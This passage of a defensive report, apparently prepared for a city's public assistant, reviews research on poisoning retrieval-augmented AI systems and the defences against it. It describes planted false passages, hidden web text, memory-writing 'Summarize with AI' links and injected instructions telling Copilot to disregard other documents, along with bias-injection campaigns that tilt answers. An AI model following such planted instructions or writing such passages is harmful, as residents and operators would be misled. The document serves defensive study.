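| *Genuine passages in the store* | *115–127* | *200* | *9,139* |

The last row matters as much as the others because Lu and colleagues searched far fewer passages than the millions in the full collections. They kept only the genuine passages that belonged to their 100 questions and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the Natural Questions store was false. Retrieval of a planted passage was almost guaranteed there, so the first two columns mainly measure the generation condition.

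MS-MARCO, where planted passages made up about 1% of the store, is a better guide to a real system. ToxicRAG got a planted passage into the top five for only 66% of the MS-MARCO questions, but its overall success rate was at least 61%. The model therefore nearly always gave the false answer when a planted passage was retrieved, so retrieval was the harder condition to meet.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each comes from a single run and the attacks may not all have been tested on the same questions. In a later experiment with apparently the same settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 71% of the Natural Questions with one model, compared with 88% in the main comparison. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain. The results still support the broader finding that one well-written passage can achieve much of what once took five.

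### What document processing does to an attack

In many poisoning experiments, researchers store each planted passage whole and ask the exact question the attacker expected. Real systems split documents into chunks, and their users word questions in their own way. If the software cuts the consultation letter in the middle of its key sentence, one chunk might resemble the question but lack the false claim, while the other might contain the claim but rank too low to be retrieved.

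Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, measured how much this weakens earlier attacks. Their system split documents into 128-token chunks and retrieved three per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers, AuthChain, the strongest earlier attack they tried, succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording the questions could roughly halve an earlier attack's already reduced success rate. An operator who tested a system with these earlier attacks might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

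The researchers then built an attack for these conditions. They trained a small language model to write the passages, rewarding it when a passage still worked after random cuts and with reworded questions. One passage of about 30 words, placed inside an ordinary document, succeeded 88% of the time. Rewording the questions lowered this to 81%, and rewording both the questions and the retrieved passages lowered it to 73%. Without the training for cuts and rewording, success fell to about 60%.

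The small model was trained on imitation systems and did not need to query the target. Its passages worked about equally well on every answering model the researchers tried, including Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates between 86% and 92%. Chunking and varied wording therefore give much less protection against an attacker who prepares for them than against a careless one.

### Why models follow retrieved text, and when they resist

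The simplest reason models repeat false passages is that operators tell them to rely on retrieved text. The system prompt in the PoisonedRAG experiments told each model to answer from the supplied passages, and to say it did not know if they lacked the answer. GOV.UK Chat's instruction to ignore previous training data has the same purpose. Grounding is meant to let a recent document override what a model learned months or years earlier, such as a fluoride level that the waterworks has since changed. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG exploit this by imitating updates, because a false correction has the same form as a true one.

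A model may also have no correct answer to compete with the false one. Before any attack, the PaLM 2 system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions correctly, even with genuine passages.

Models resisted planted passages mostly because they had also been given genuine ones. In one example from Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 answered correctly after reading a planted passage that credited the words of a Christmas carol to John Newton and a genuine one that credited William Chatterton Dix. Knowledge from training seems to have helped less. When all five passages were planted, PaLM 2 gave the false answer at least 99% of the time, although it presumably knew some of the true answers.

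When the planted text was clumsy, the models sometimes still answered correctly from what they had learned in training. GPT-3.5 correctly named the acetate ion even though every passage it read was false, because the planted text had mentioned the real name. In another case, the planted passage set its claim in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification and then gave the true answer, but the automatic count wrongly recorded this as a successful attack.

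The attack's success also depends on the system's design. Zou and colleagues tested two more elaborate kinds of RAG, which assess retrieved passages before relying on them, and the attack succeeded 73% to 87% of the time. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, it succeeded 52% to 72% of the time. The agent writes its own search terms, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for.

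This suggests that false claims about local facts are more dangerous for the city than false claims about widely discussed topics. A model's training data probably includes a lot about whether fluoride prevents tooth decay, but nothing about last month's readings at the local waterworks. If the store holds only one genuine report on those readings, there is little to contradict a planted letter.

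### Ways into the store

An attacker has to get the passage into the store before either condition matters. An editable wiki is the most obvious route. Zou and colleagues cite a cautious estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A staff wiki at the city may have fewer people watching for bad edits, although an attacker would first need an employee's access.

An insider can mount a similar attack through shared company files. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from the files they can open. They describe Copilot as a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them.

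In one demonstration, a saleswoman at an invented company wanted to mislead the sales director. She couldn't change the genuine sales report, so she wrote a false one and shared it. When the director asked Copilot about sales, it gave the figures from both reports, pointed out that they disagreed and linked to each. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because the director would probably become suspicious.

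The false figures alone were not enough, but the attack worked once the false report also contained instructions for Copilot to disregard other documents. Similar instructions could stop Copilot from citing its sources. Both additions are prompt injection as defined in this report.

This looks inconsistent with PoisonedRAG, where false claims worked without any instructions. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues told their models to answer concisely, which leaves little room to report a disagreement. They also counted any reply that contained the false answer, so they would have counted Copilot's two-sided reply as a successful attack. An assistant that shows conflicting sources gives its user a chance to notice the attack, if the user reads past the first paragraph.

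RoyChowdhury and colleagues also report that a document could still affect Copilot's answers after its owner deleted it. An operator who deletes a poisoned file should therefore ask the question again to check that the false answer is gone.

If an assistant searches a mailbox, even an outsider who knows the address can add to what it reads by sending an e-mail. The city's enquiries inbox would be open to anyone, unlike the staff wiki.

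Crawled web pages are just as open to tampering, and software may collect text that visitors don't see. Hu and colleagues built a home page for a fictitious academic and added planted text that browsers do not display. Their system answered 40 questions correctly from the original page, but only two after it collected the altered version. The researchers propose this to help site owners stop others from reusing their pages without permission, but a malicious owner could hide false claims in the same way. An employee who reviews pages in a browser before approving them would not see the hidden text.

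### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to write to the memory that some assistants keep between conversations. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

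Microsoft examined links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The practice had probably spread with the help of free tools for making the links, which were advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Unlike a planted document, the link carries an instruction rather than evidence, which makes it a form of prompt injection. It affects only the person who clicks, whereas a poisoned document can mislead everyone who asks about its subject. However, the attacker doesn't need to predict a particular question. A resident might click such a button on a water-filter company's blog and, weeks later, ask the same assistant whether tap water is safe. If the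 assistant saved the instruction, that answer and many others could favor the company. Cleaning the city's document store would not fix this, because the resident would have to delete the note from their assistant's memory.

Microsoft's figures count only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether the assistant's later recommendations changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own Copilot. Its most alarming example, in which a company commits millions to a supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells tools for detecting such links. The findings are good evidence that ordinary marketers have adopted the technique, but they don't show whether it works.

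### From the laboratory to a live index

A large store alone gives little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, again with five planted passages per question, and it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. Adding genuine passages displaces a planted one from the results only if they are more similar to the question, which is unlikely when the planted passage was written for that exact question.

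But the researchers placed their passages directly in a frozen copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. On the live site, a false edit has to survive until the operator next copies the page, a step that laboratory success rates leave out. If one edit in ten lasted that long, a 95% success rate would fall to about 9.5% per attempt.

A live system may also rank passages by more than similarity. GOV.UK Chat uses document type and date, and a web search engine ranks pages from many competing sites by its own criteria. An attack that relies on closely resembling the question would probably do worse against such systems. It would do better on obscure questions, for which few genuine pages exist.

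The models and questions in these studies limit the comparison further. PoisonedRAG's results come from models from 2023 and ToxicRAG's from small ones, so neither shows how the leading models of late 2026 would handle conflicting passages. Most of the questions had one short answer, whereas a resident who asks whether fluoridation is worthwhile expects a discussion. An attacker may find it easier to slant that discussion with true but one-sided passages than to insert a falsehood.

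The city should therefore not apply one success rate to its whole assistant. Its collection of consultation letters closely resembles the laboratory conditions because it is small, outsiders can add to it, and several letters may be the only text on a local question. If the assistant ranks those letters by similarity alone, the city should assume that a well-prepared false letter has a good chance of working. The published rates are a much weaker guide to its web search, where an attacker must first get the search engine to return a page.

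## How true but one-sided passages tilt an answer

A resident who asks whether fluoridation is worthwhile wants to know how the arguments compare, so an attacker can change the answer by changing which arguments the model reads. In bias injection, the planted text can all be true. The model reads only the top $k$ retrieved passages, so each planted passage among them leaves less room for the other side's arguments.

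Suppose the city's store holds ten sound passages on fluoridation, half mainly about its benefits and half mainly about its risks, and the assistant normally retrieves a mixture. Someone then submits five accurate letters about the risks to the public consultation, each written as a direct answer to the resident's question. The letters match the question more closely than a dental-health report or council minutes would, because those also cover other matters. If the letters fill all five places in the retrieved results, the model receives nothing about the benefits.

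A model may detect a false claim about the legal limit because it conflicts with any genuine passage that gives the right figure. A true statement about a risk doesn't conflict with a true statement about a benefit, so the model has no contradiction to detect and fact-checking will find little wrong.

Wu and Saxena call this attack Epistemic Bias Injection. In one of their examples, about the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents, the planted passage describes several parents reporting lasting fatigue in their children after vaccination. Their reports could well be true, but they are no evidence that the vaccine caused the fatigue. In the slanted answer, the vaccine is generally considered safe but has raised concerns among "some experts", so the parents' concerns are also misattributed to experts.

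### A score for which way a passage leans

To measure the tilt, Wu and Saxena needed to express a passage's viewpoint as a number. They assume that when passages answer the same question, their differences in viewpoint show up as a direction in embedding space. They find that direction with principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which data vary most.

The calculation starts with $J$ anchor passages, $d_1$ to $d_J$, that take differing views on one question. The polarization axis $u$ is the direction of length 1 along which their embeddings, $E(d_1)$ to $E(d_J)$, are most spread out:

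$$
u=\underset{\lVert w\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}\big(w^{\top}E(d_1),\dots,w^{\top}E(d_J)\big)
$$

The polarization score of any passage $d$ is its position along that axis:

$$
PS(d)=u^{\top}E(d)
$$

Suppose four anchor passages have the embeddings (5, 3), (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, −3). The first entry is the same in all four, perhaps because they are all about fluoridation, and only the second varies. The axis is therefore (0, 1), and a new passage at (4, 2) scores 2. The axis could equally be (0, −1), which would make the score −2, so whether a positive score means support or opposition has to be worked out for each question.

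Bias is then the distance between a passage's score and that of a reference passage, such as one that a person has judged to be neutral:

$$
\Delta PS=\lvert PS(d)-PS(d_{\text{ref}})\rvert
$$

The experiments compare the attacked system with the same system before the attack. For example, suppose the five passages retrieved for the resident's question score −0.04, −0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.03, which average 0. If planted passages that each score 0.15 replace the first four, the average becomes (4 × 0.15 + 0.03) / 5 = 0.126. The attacker has not altered any of the genuine passages, and the only one still retrieved already leaned slightly the attacker's way.

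To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly each passage from 50 questions supported or opposed the proposition. The two rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.896 (1 would be perfect agreement). Both measures were automatic, and no panel of people rated the passages.

The score also has a design weakness, because nothing in its calculation refers to viewpoint. If the anchor passages differed more in style than in opinion, with personal stories at one end and statistics at the other, the axis would measure style. The scores of two passages can also never differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. If an embedding model put "fluoridation is worth the cost" very close to "fluoridation is not worth the cost", the two would therefore get nearly the same score.

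### What the planted passages did

The main experiment used 452 open-ended questions and a store of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, a 14-billion-parameter language model wrote eight passages with differing views. The researchers picked the two with the most extreme scores and told the model to write ten variations of each while keeping to the facts. About three-quarters of these variations were both closer to the question and more extreme than the genuine passages.

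They then planted one, five or ten passages from one side, retrieved five passages per question and compared the answers with those from the untouched store. The ranges below cover attacks in both directions. The last column gives the shift as a percentage of 0.060, the average absolute score of the answers before the attack.

| Passages planted per question | Retrieved places they filled | Places left with relevant genuine passages | Shift in the answers |
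|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% | – |
| 1 | 19–20% | 54% | 67–92% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 6–7% | 125–203% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 1–2% | 132–203% |

A single planted passage was retrieved almost every time, and it produced about half the shift that five did. Planting ten instead of five made little difference, because five already filled nearly every place among the retrieved passages.

The shift of 203% looks large because it is a percentage of a small number. With five planted passages, the answers moved by about 0.08 in one direction and 0.12 in the other, while the average of the retrieved passages moved by about 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. The model therefore passed on most, but not all, of the bias. Wu and Saxena say that nobody yet knows how large a shift must be to change what a reader thinks.

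The model was told to think critically about the passages and reach its own conclusion, not to summarise them, which may have increased the effect. Wu and Saxena take the result as evidence that critical thinking doesn't protect a model. But a model told to reach a conclusion after reading five passages for one side will probably choose that side. An assistant told to describe the main arguments and identify any its sources leave out might do better.

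A larger model gave little protection. With five planted passages, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shifted by 115% to 185%, compared with 132% to 179% for Llama 3 8B. With only one planted passage, GPT-4.1 shifted less, by about 40% compared with 79% to 100% for Llama. This may be because a more capable model is better at weighing one slanted source against four others, which doesn't help when all five are slanted.

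### Smaller shares and larger stores

The Wikipedia experiment favoured the attacker because a typical question had only about ten relevant genuine passages, so five planted ones equalled half that number. In a set of Reddit discussions with more genuine material, five planted passages equalled about a tenth of the genuine ones. The answers there shifted by only 31% to 35% of a smaller starting score, or about 0.01. The two sets also involve different tasks, so the planted share may not explain the whole difference, but an operator shouldn't expect the Wikipedia figures to hold on a topic with many genuine sources.

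There is also some doubt about whether the planted passages were true, since only software checked them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, addressed both problems. Two people reviewed 252 of their 588 planted documents and, after settling disagreements, found that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim. The planted documents made up less than 1% of the 51,898 documents in the store, but between 6.4% and 18.9% on average of those arguing for or against the proposition on each topic.

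The test covered 210 questions on 42 contested topics. Another language model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. With an untouched store, answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.04, meaning that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 4 in every 100. The table shows the results as the planted share grew.

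| Planted share of the arguments on a topic | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

Even at the highest share, only 1.4 to 1.7 of the five documents the model read were planted. An attacker doesn't have to displace all the opposing documents, because one or two planted ones can tilt the answer when the genuine sources are evenly divided. Answers from four models by other developers leaned the same way as the planted documents, though Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged only −0.10 when those documents were opposed.

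These results are better evidence for the city than the Wikipedia experiment, because the planted share is more realistic and the main model is newer. But Yang and colleagues told the models to answer in three to five sentences, to use only the retrieved documents and never to call them insufficient. Answers that follow those instructions can't warn the reader that the documents mostly took one side. The average also hides how the answers are spread, since 105 strongly supportive answers and 105 strongly opposing ones average 0, just as 210 neutral ones do.

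### Tilting a whole topic

Residents ask different questions about fluoridation, such as whether it is worthwhile, what it costs and whether other cities have stopped. In *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tries to influence the answers to all such questions at once. The attacker starts with existing documents that already argue for one side. A language model edits them lightly so that they touch on more of the likely questions, and a program adds a short string of words chosen to raise their ranking.

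The researchers took more than 80 topics from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against, and generated up to 40 questions on each. The system retrieved three passages per question. The favoured side's share of these passages rose by 16 to 26 percentage points with retrievers that the attacker could not inspect.

On a scale from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting), the answers under attack differed from the originals by about 0.5 on average. But answers also differed by about 0.25 between runs with no attack, so the attack accounts for only about half of the 0.5, or an eighth of the scale.

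Much of the gain came from the added string. In a separate test, the favoured side's share of the top three rose by 27 points with the full attack but by only 8 without the string. *Topic-FlipRAG* therefore combines bias injection with ranking manipulation, and its results are weaker evidence of what honest-looking letters could do alone.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, describes an attacker who also targets subjects related to the main topic. Someone who wanted to turn residents against fluoridation might plant passages about corroded pipes, the council's spending and sales of bottled water. Each answer would look reasonable, and a reviewer who checked only the answers about fluoridation would miss most of the campaign.

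The test used 40 topics, with an average of 146 questions each, and a store of 679,402 passages, mostly from web searches. The same ten planted documents had to cover every question in a topic. With BGE, a common retriever, at least one of them reached the model on 39% to 44% of questions, and 27% to 33% of the answers moved in the attacker's direction. With a stronger retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, planted documents reached the model on only 13% to 16% of questions, and 12% to 14% of the answers moved that way.

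Some of that movement was probably chance. When the researchers tried two older attacks with Qwen3-Embedding, planted text reached the model on about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 6% of answers still moved in the direction the attacker wanted. If a similar share moved by chance under *DiscourseFlip*, the attack changed fewer than one answer in ten with the better retriever. Judging by the paper's references, the answering models also appear to have been versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B modified not to refuse requests, which may take sides more readily than the originals.

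Retrieving more passages was not a simple fix. When Gong and colleagues raised the number of passages retrieved, $k$, from 1 to 9, the share of questions on which a planted document reached the model rose from 17% to 42%. The shift in opinion peaked at $k=7$ and then fell slightly, as genuine passages diluted the planted ones. Telling the model to stay neutral on the main topic helped more, but about 60% of the affected answers still shifted, since many of the questions didn't mention that topic.

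Neither attack is limited to true statements, so the results don't isolate the effect of bias injection. They do show how few documents an attacker might need to influence the answers to many related questions.

### Whether readers change their minds

A tilted answer matters most if it changes what people think. For *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues split 54 students into two equal groups. For three rounds on each of two topics, one group used an ordinary question-answering system and the other used a poisoned one. The students then gave their opinions, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

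The average on whether people should become vegetarian was 0.45 with the ordinary system and 0.61 with the one poisoned in favour. The average on whether humans should colonise space was 0.76 with the ordinary system and 0.59 with the one poisoned against. The researchers apparently asked for opinions only at the end, so with 27 people in each group, some of the gap could have existed before anyone read an answer.

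The *DiscourseFlip* study was better designed, because Gong and colleagues asked students for their opinions before and after they used the system. They split 81 students into three groups and tested two topics, the politician Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. The group with the ordinary system hardly changed its views. In the group with the poisoned system, 52% of students moved in the attacker's direction, and the average shift was 23% to 24%. The 52% is a rough estimate because each group had only about 27 students, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to 70%.

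The third group used the poisoned system and was asked to spot manipulation. Only 22% identified the real target on the first topic and 7% on the second. The researchers conclude that the attack is well hidden, but their figures also support a less alarming reading. On the first topic, another 52% suspected manipulation but blamed the wrong subject, so about three-quarters of the group suspected something. However, these students had been told to look for manipulation, and a resident asking about tap water would not be.

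Both studies measured opinions right after the students read the answers, so neither shows whether the change lasted a week or would persist after a conversation with someone who disagreed.

### What a neutral answer would be

To judge that an answer is tilted, an operator needs some idea of what an untilted one would look like. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by comparing answers before and after an attack. Suppose the city's store had come entirely from a dental association, and a group of toxicologists then submitted five accurate letters on risks the association had left out. The polarization score could jump just as it would under an attack, even though the answer had improved. A jump in the score is therefore a reason to read the new passages, but it doesn't prove an attack.

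Giving each side equal space doesn't solve the problem either. If nine of ten well-run studies find that a treatment works and one finds that it doesn't, an answer that gives each result a paragraph might score close to 0 but would still mislead the reader. Equal space would also help an attacker whose side has little evidence, because that side would get half the answer without having to displace any opposing material. Yang and colleagues propose a fixed mixture of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and apply it to questions on which both sides have real support. On the safety of a well-tested vaccine, the same rule could create the doubt that an attacker wanted.

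Some researchers set a different standard for each kind of question. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report news, separates factual questions, requests to argue for a position, questions with a loaded premise, questions about what should be done, and open-ended questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses similar categories and counts it as a failure to treat a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Under these standards, arguing one side is neutral if the user asked for that. Both papers have so far applied the standards only to the American left and right.

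The resident's question is partly about facts and partly about values. How much decay fluoridation prevents, and at what dose harm begins, are factual matters, so the answer should follow the weight of the evidence even if that favours one side. Whether the benefit justifies the cost, or justifies treating people's water without asking each of them, depends on values, so the assistant should describe the main positions without choosing one. An answer that strongly favours one side on the facts and neither side on the values could be exactly right, but a single score for the whole text would mark it as biased.

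For the part that depends on values, one option is to ask people who disagree. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) calls an answer neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it about equally. In its survey, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average, and these answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with one-sided ones. This is encouraging for a public service, but approval is a poor guide to facts, because both sides might be content with an answer that gives weak evidence too much weight.

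An assistant can also look neutral by avoiding the question. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Some answers are too short and general to object to. Others list facts for each side at length, then say the matter is still debated. A resident who wants to know whether the water is safe to drink would learn nothing useful from either, but an operator who tested only for bias would give both the top score.

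The city could ask people who know the evidence to write a reference answer for each contested topic, listing the facts that any good answer must include and the judgements it should leave to the reader. Testers could then compare the assistant's answers with that reference instead of with its answers from last month. Opponents of fluoridation might object to the reference, but they could read it and point to the sentence they think is wrong.

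## Protecting retrieved data and testing the protection

With a reference answer, the city can tell that its assistant favors one side, but residents may already have read the slanted answer by then. An operator can stop a planted passage at several earlier points, starting before it enters the store. Each protection takes staff time, slows the system or removes some useful passages.

### Controlling and recording what enters the store

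The simplest protection is to let only named employees add or edit passages and have a second person approve each change. This takes staff time and delays updates. Reviewers should read the text that the software extracted, because a browser may hide words that the model will receive. The city could leave out consultation letters, but they may be its only record of what residents think. A compromise is to keep them in a separate collection that the assistant searches only for questions about public opinion. The assistant would then answer a question about the legal limit for fluoride from laboratory reports alone.

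The software should record each passage's provenance: who submitted it, which file or web address it came from, who approved it and when it arrived. A digital fingerprint of the text reveals later edits. The software has to create the provenance record itself, because a false letter can carry any date or a laboratory's name. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, assume that an attacker controls everything a document states about itself.

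Provenance lets the city limit how much any one source contributes to an answer, or remove everything from a source at once. It does not guarantee that a passage is true, since an employee can unknowingly upload a false report. The provenance record may also contain letter writers' personal data, which the city then has to protect.

### What screening catches

Screening software can reject exact copies, hidden text and obvious instructions to the model before a passage enters the store. False or slanted claims are harder to catch. As *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, attackers write planted passages to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a filter that checks only the text relies on evidence the attacker controls.

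Other filters check passages only after the system retrieves them for a question. Kumar and Sahaym ran several of these filters on four document collections, using a desktop processor without a graphics card.

| What the filter looks for | Genuine passages wrongly blocked | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and near-copies | 3.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Text that a language model predicts poorly | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
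| Uneven predictability or unusual similarity to the question (RAGuard) | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| Groups of very similar passages (TrustRAG, first stage) | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Contradictions between passages | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

The filter for poorly predicted text blocks few genuine passages, but it missed every one of PoisonedRAG's own planted passages for Natural Questions.

Published detection rates can also be misleading. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each planted passage, which makes it easier to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 published defence evaluations they examined, at least eight used passages that contained the question, and twelve did not report how many genuine passages the defence blocked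 at the setting it would use in practice.

How well a filter works also depends on how many planted passages are retrieved. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question but none with five, probably because few ordinary passages were left for comparison. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters of passages, so it may instead miss planted passages that are too few to form a recognisable cluster. It may also remove legitimate sources that agree with one another.

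*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combining defences worked better than using one alone but still left some risk.

### Why fact-checking passes slanted truth

Fact-checking can catch a false claim about the legal limit if the checker has a reliable source for the right figure. Fact-checking does little against bias injection. Wu and Saxena ran an automatic checker, WikiCheck, on each sentence of their planted passages and of ordinary ones. WikiCheck reached no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in either group. Of the rest, it rated as supported 73% to 79% of those in planted passages and 63% of those in ordinary passages.

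Some sentences are true only in the context of their passage, and the checker makes mistakes, so the lower figure does not mean that over a third of the claims in ordinary passages were false. But a filter that removed passages with poorly supported claims would still tend to remove genuine passages before planted ones.

### Choosing passages for variety

If five letters make the same argument, the retriever could keep one and use the other places for something different. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) does this by choosing passages one at a time. For a question $q$ and the set $S$ of passages already chosen, it picks the candidate $d$ with the highest value of

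$$
\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)
$$

The first term raises a passage's score for similarity to the question, and the second lowers it for similarity to a passage already chosen. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and MMR has already picked one planted letter. Another letter with a similarity of 0.94 to the question and 0.96 to the first letter scores −0.01. A dental report with similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 scores 0.10, so MMR picks it next.

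The example also shows two weaknesses of MMR. It has nothing to compare its first choice with, so the planted letter closest to the question still gets in. And an irrelevant parking notice, with a similarity of 0.10 to the question and 0.05 to the letter already chosen, scores 0.025, which is higher than the second letter's score.

SMART, a related method, also accounts for contradictions between passages. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third approach, which adds random noise to the question's embedding, searches with several altered versions and favours passages that appear often and rank highly. Wu and Saxena call this defence BRRA, although Wang and colleagues use that name for their attack.

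The table shows Wu and Saxena's results with five planted passages per question. The last column gives the shift as a percentage of each method's average absolute polarization score before the attack. The last row is their own defence, BiasDef.

| Method | Relevant passages, clean store | Planted passages, after attack | Relevant passages, after attack | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64% | 92–93% | 6–7% | 125–203% |
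| MMR | 34% | 22–23% | 26–27% | 87–118% |
| SMART | 35% | 21% | 26–27% | 80–105% |
| Query noise (BRRA) | 58% | 19% | 5–6% | 122–202% |
| BiasDef | 56% | 19% | 48% | 12–28% |

MMR and SMART cut planted passages to between a fifth and a quarter of those retrieved, but they nearly halved the share of relevant passages even without an attack. Under attack, the answers still shifted about as much as when an undefended system retrieved a single planted passage.

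Query noise hardly reduced the bias. Wu and Saxena explain that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise changes the search results very little. The 19% in the table may be a mistake, because the retrieved passages were as biased as those of the undefended system, where planted passages made up over 90% of the results.

### BiasDef

BiasDef looks for passages that both match the question unusually well and lean the same way:

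1. Retrieve more candidates than the model will read, and calculate a polarization axis from their embeddings.
2. Give each candidate two numbers, its similarity to the question and its polarization score.
3. Lower a similarity threshold from 1 towards 0. At each point, use the KL divergence to compare the polarization scores of the candidates above and below the threshold. Where the two groups differ most, treat those above it as suspects.
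4. Clear suspects whose polarization scores resemble those of the other candidates, as long as this makes the two groups more distinct.
5. Add any other candidates whose embeddings are close to those of the remaining suspects.
6. Remove the suspects and give the model the best $k$ passages that are left.

In the city's store, the five planted letters might have similarities above 0.9 and polarization scores near 0.15, while the genuine reports have lower similarities, with polarization scores scattered around 0. The threshold would fall between the two groups.

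Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef reduced answer bias more than 6.2-fold compared with SMART and 8.8-fold compared with no defence. Both figures appear to be averages of six ratios, one for each test condition, and in one condition BiasDef's shift was so small that SMART's was about 20 times as large. Dividing the average shifts instead gives a reduction of about 3.8-fold compared with SMART and 6.3-fold compared with no defence. BiasDef still did best by a wide margin.

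However, it seems to either remove every planted passage or leave many in place. It removed them all for over 70% of questions, but when five were planted per question, planted passages still took 19% of the places on average. If the 70% figure also holds for that test, they filled more than 60% of the places on the remaining questions.

BiasDef adds about half a second per question and loses some relevant passages when there is no attack. It could also remove accurate letters like those from the toxicologists.

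Wu and Saxena did not test BiasDef against an attacker who knows how it works. Their results suggest that such an attacker might succeed by planting passages that are less similar to the question or less extreme in viewpoint. With five passages planted per question, 60% to 67% of these passages got past BiasDef, compared with 19% to 20% of those that were both very similar and extreme. A milder passage should shift the answer less, but the tests don't show how much.

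### Balancing the evidence

The defence that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026 balances the viewpoints in the retrieved documents rather than trying to identify planted passages. A small language model labels the top 20 candidates as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then fills the fixed two–two–one mixture with the highest-ranked documents in each category, searching down to rank 50 if a category falls short. It also adds an instruction to weigh both sides fairly.

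At the highest planted share, the defence moved the average stance of the answers from +0.37 to +0.02 when the planted documents were in favour, and from −0.33 to +0.02 when they were against. Across all eight combinations of planted share and direction, it brought the average closer to 0 by an estimated 0.106 to 0.350, though at the lowest share the improvement could have been due to chance. Most of the effect came from selecting the documents. In tests at the two highest shares, selection alone brought the average closer to 0 by 0.19 to 0.29, and the instruction alone by 0.02 to 0.13.

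MMR let through slightly fewer planted documents than balancing did, but when the planted documents took the "against" side, its answers averaged −0.15, compared with +0.04 for balancing without the instruction. Variety does not ensure balance, because documents can differ in wording and argument while all taking the same side.

The labelling took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics card and nearly a second without one. When the store held no poisoned data, the defence did not noticeably harm the answers. An automatic judge's rating of how well they covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

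Labelling errors can make an attack worse. In one test, planted documents supported electronic voting machines by criticising online voting. The classifier labelled two of them as opposing the machines, and the number of planted documents that reached the model rose from three to four. An attacker who knew about the defence might exploit this kind of error, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

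### Limiting what one source can do

With provenance records, the city can limit how many passages each source contributes to an answer. If the limit is one, five letters from the same sender can contribute only one passage in total. But a laboratory report with three relevant passages can also contribute only one, and an attacker who sends letters under five names can still contribute five.

Another approach is to answer from separate groups of passages and combine the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RobustRAG. In one variant, the model answers the question once for each group, and software counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without the passages.

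Suppose the city puts each of ten passages in its own group. Six give the fluoride level as 0.7 milligrams per litre, one planted letter gives it as 2.1, and the other three are irrelevant. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, 0.7 is kept and 2.1 is dropped. The letter can affect only one of the ten answers, however persuasive it is.

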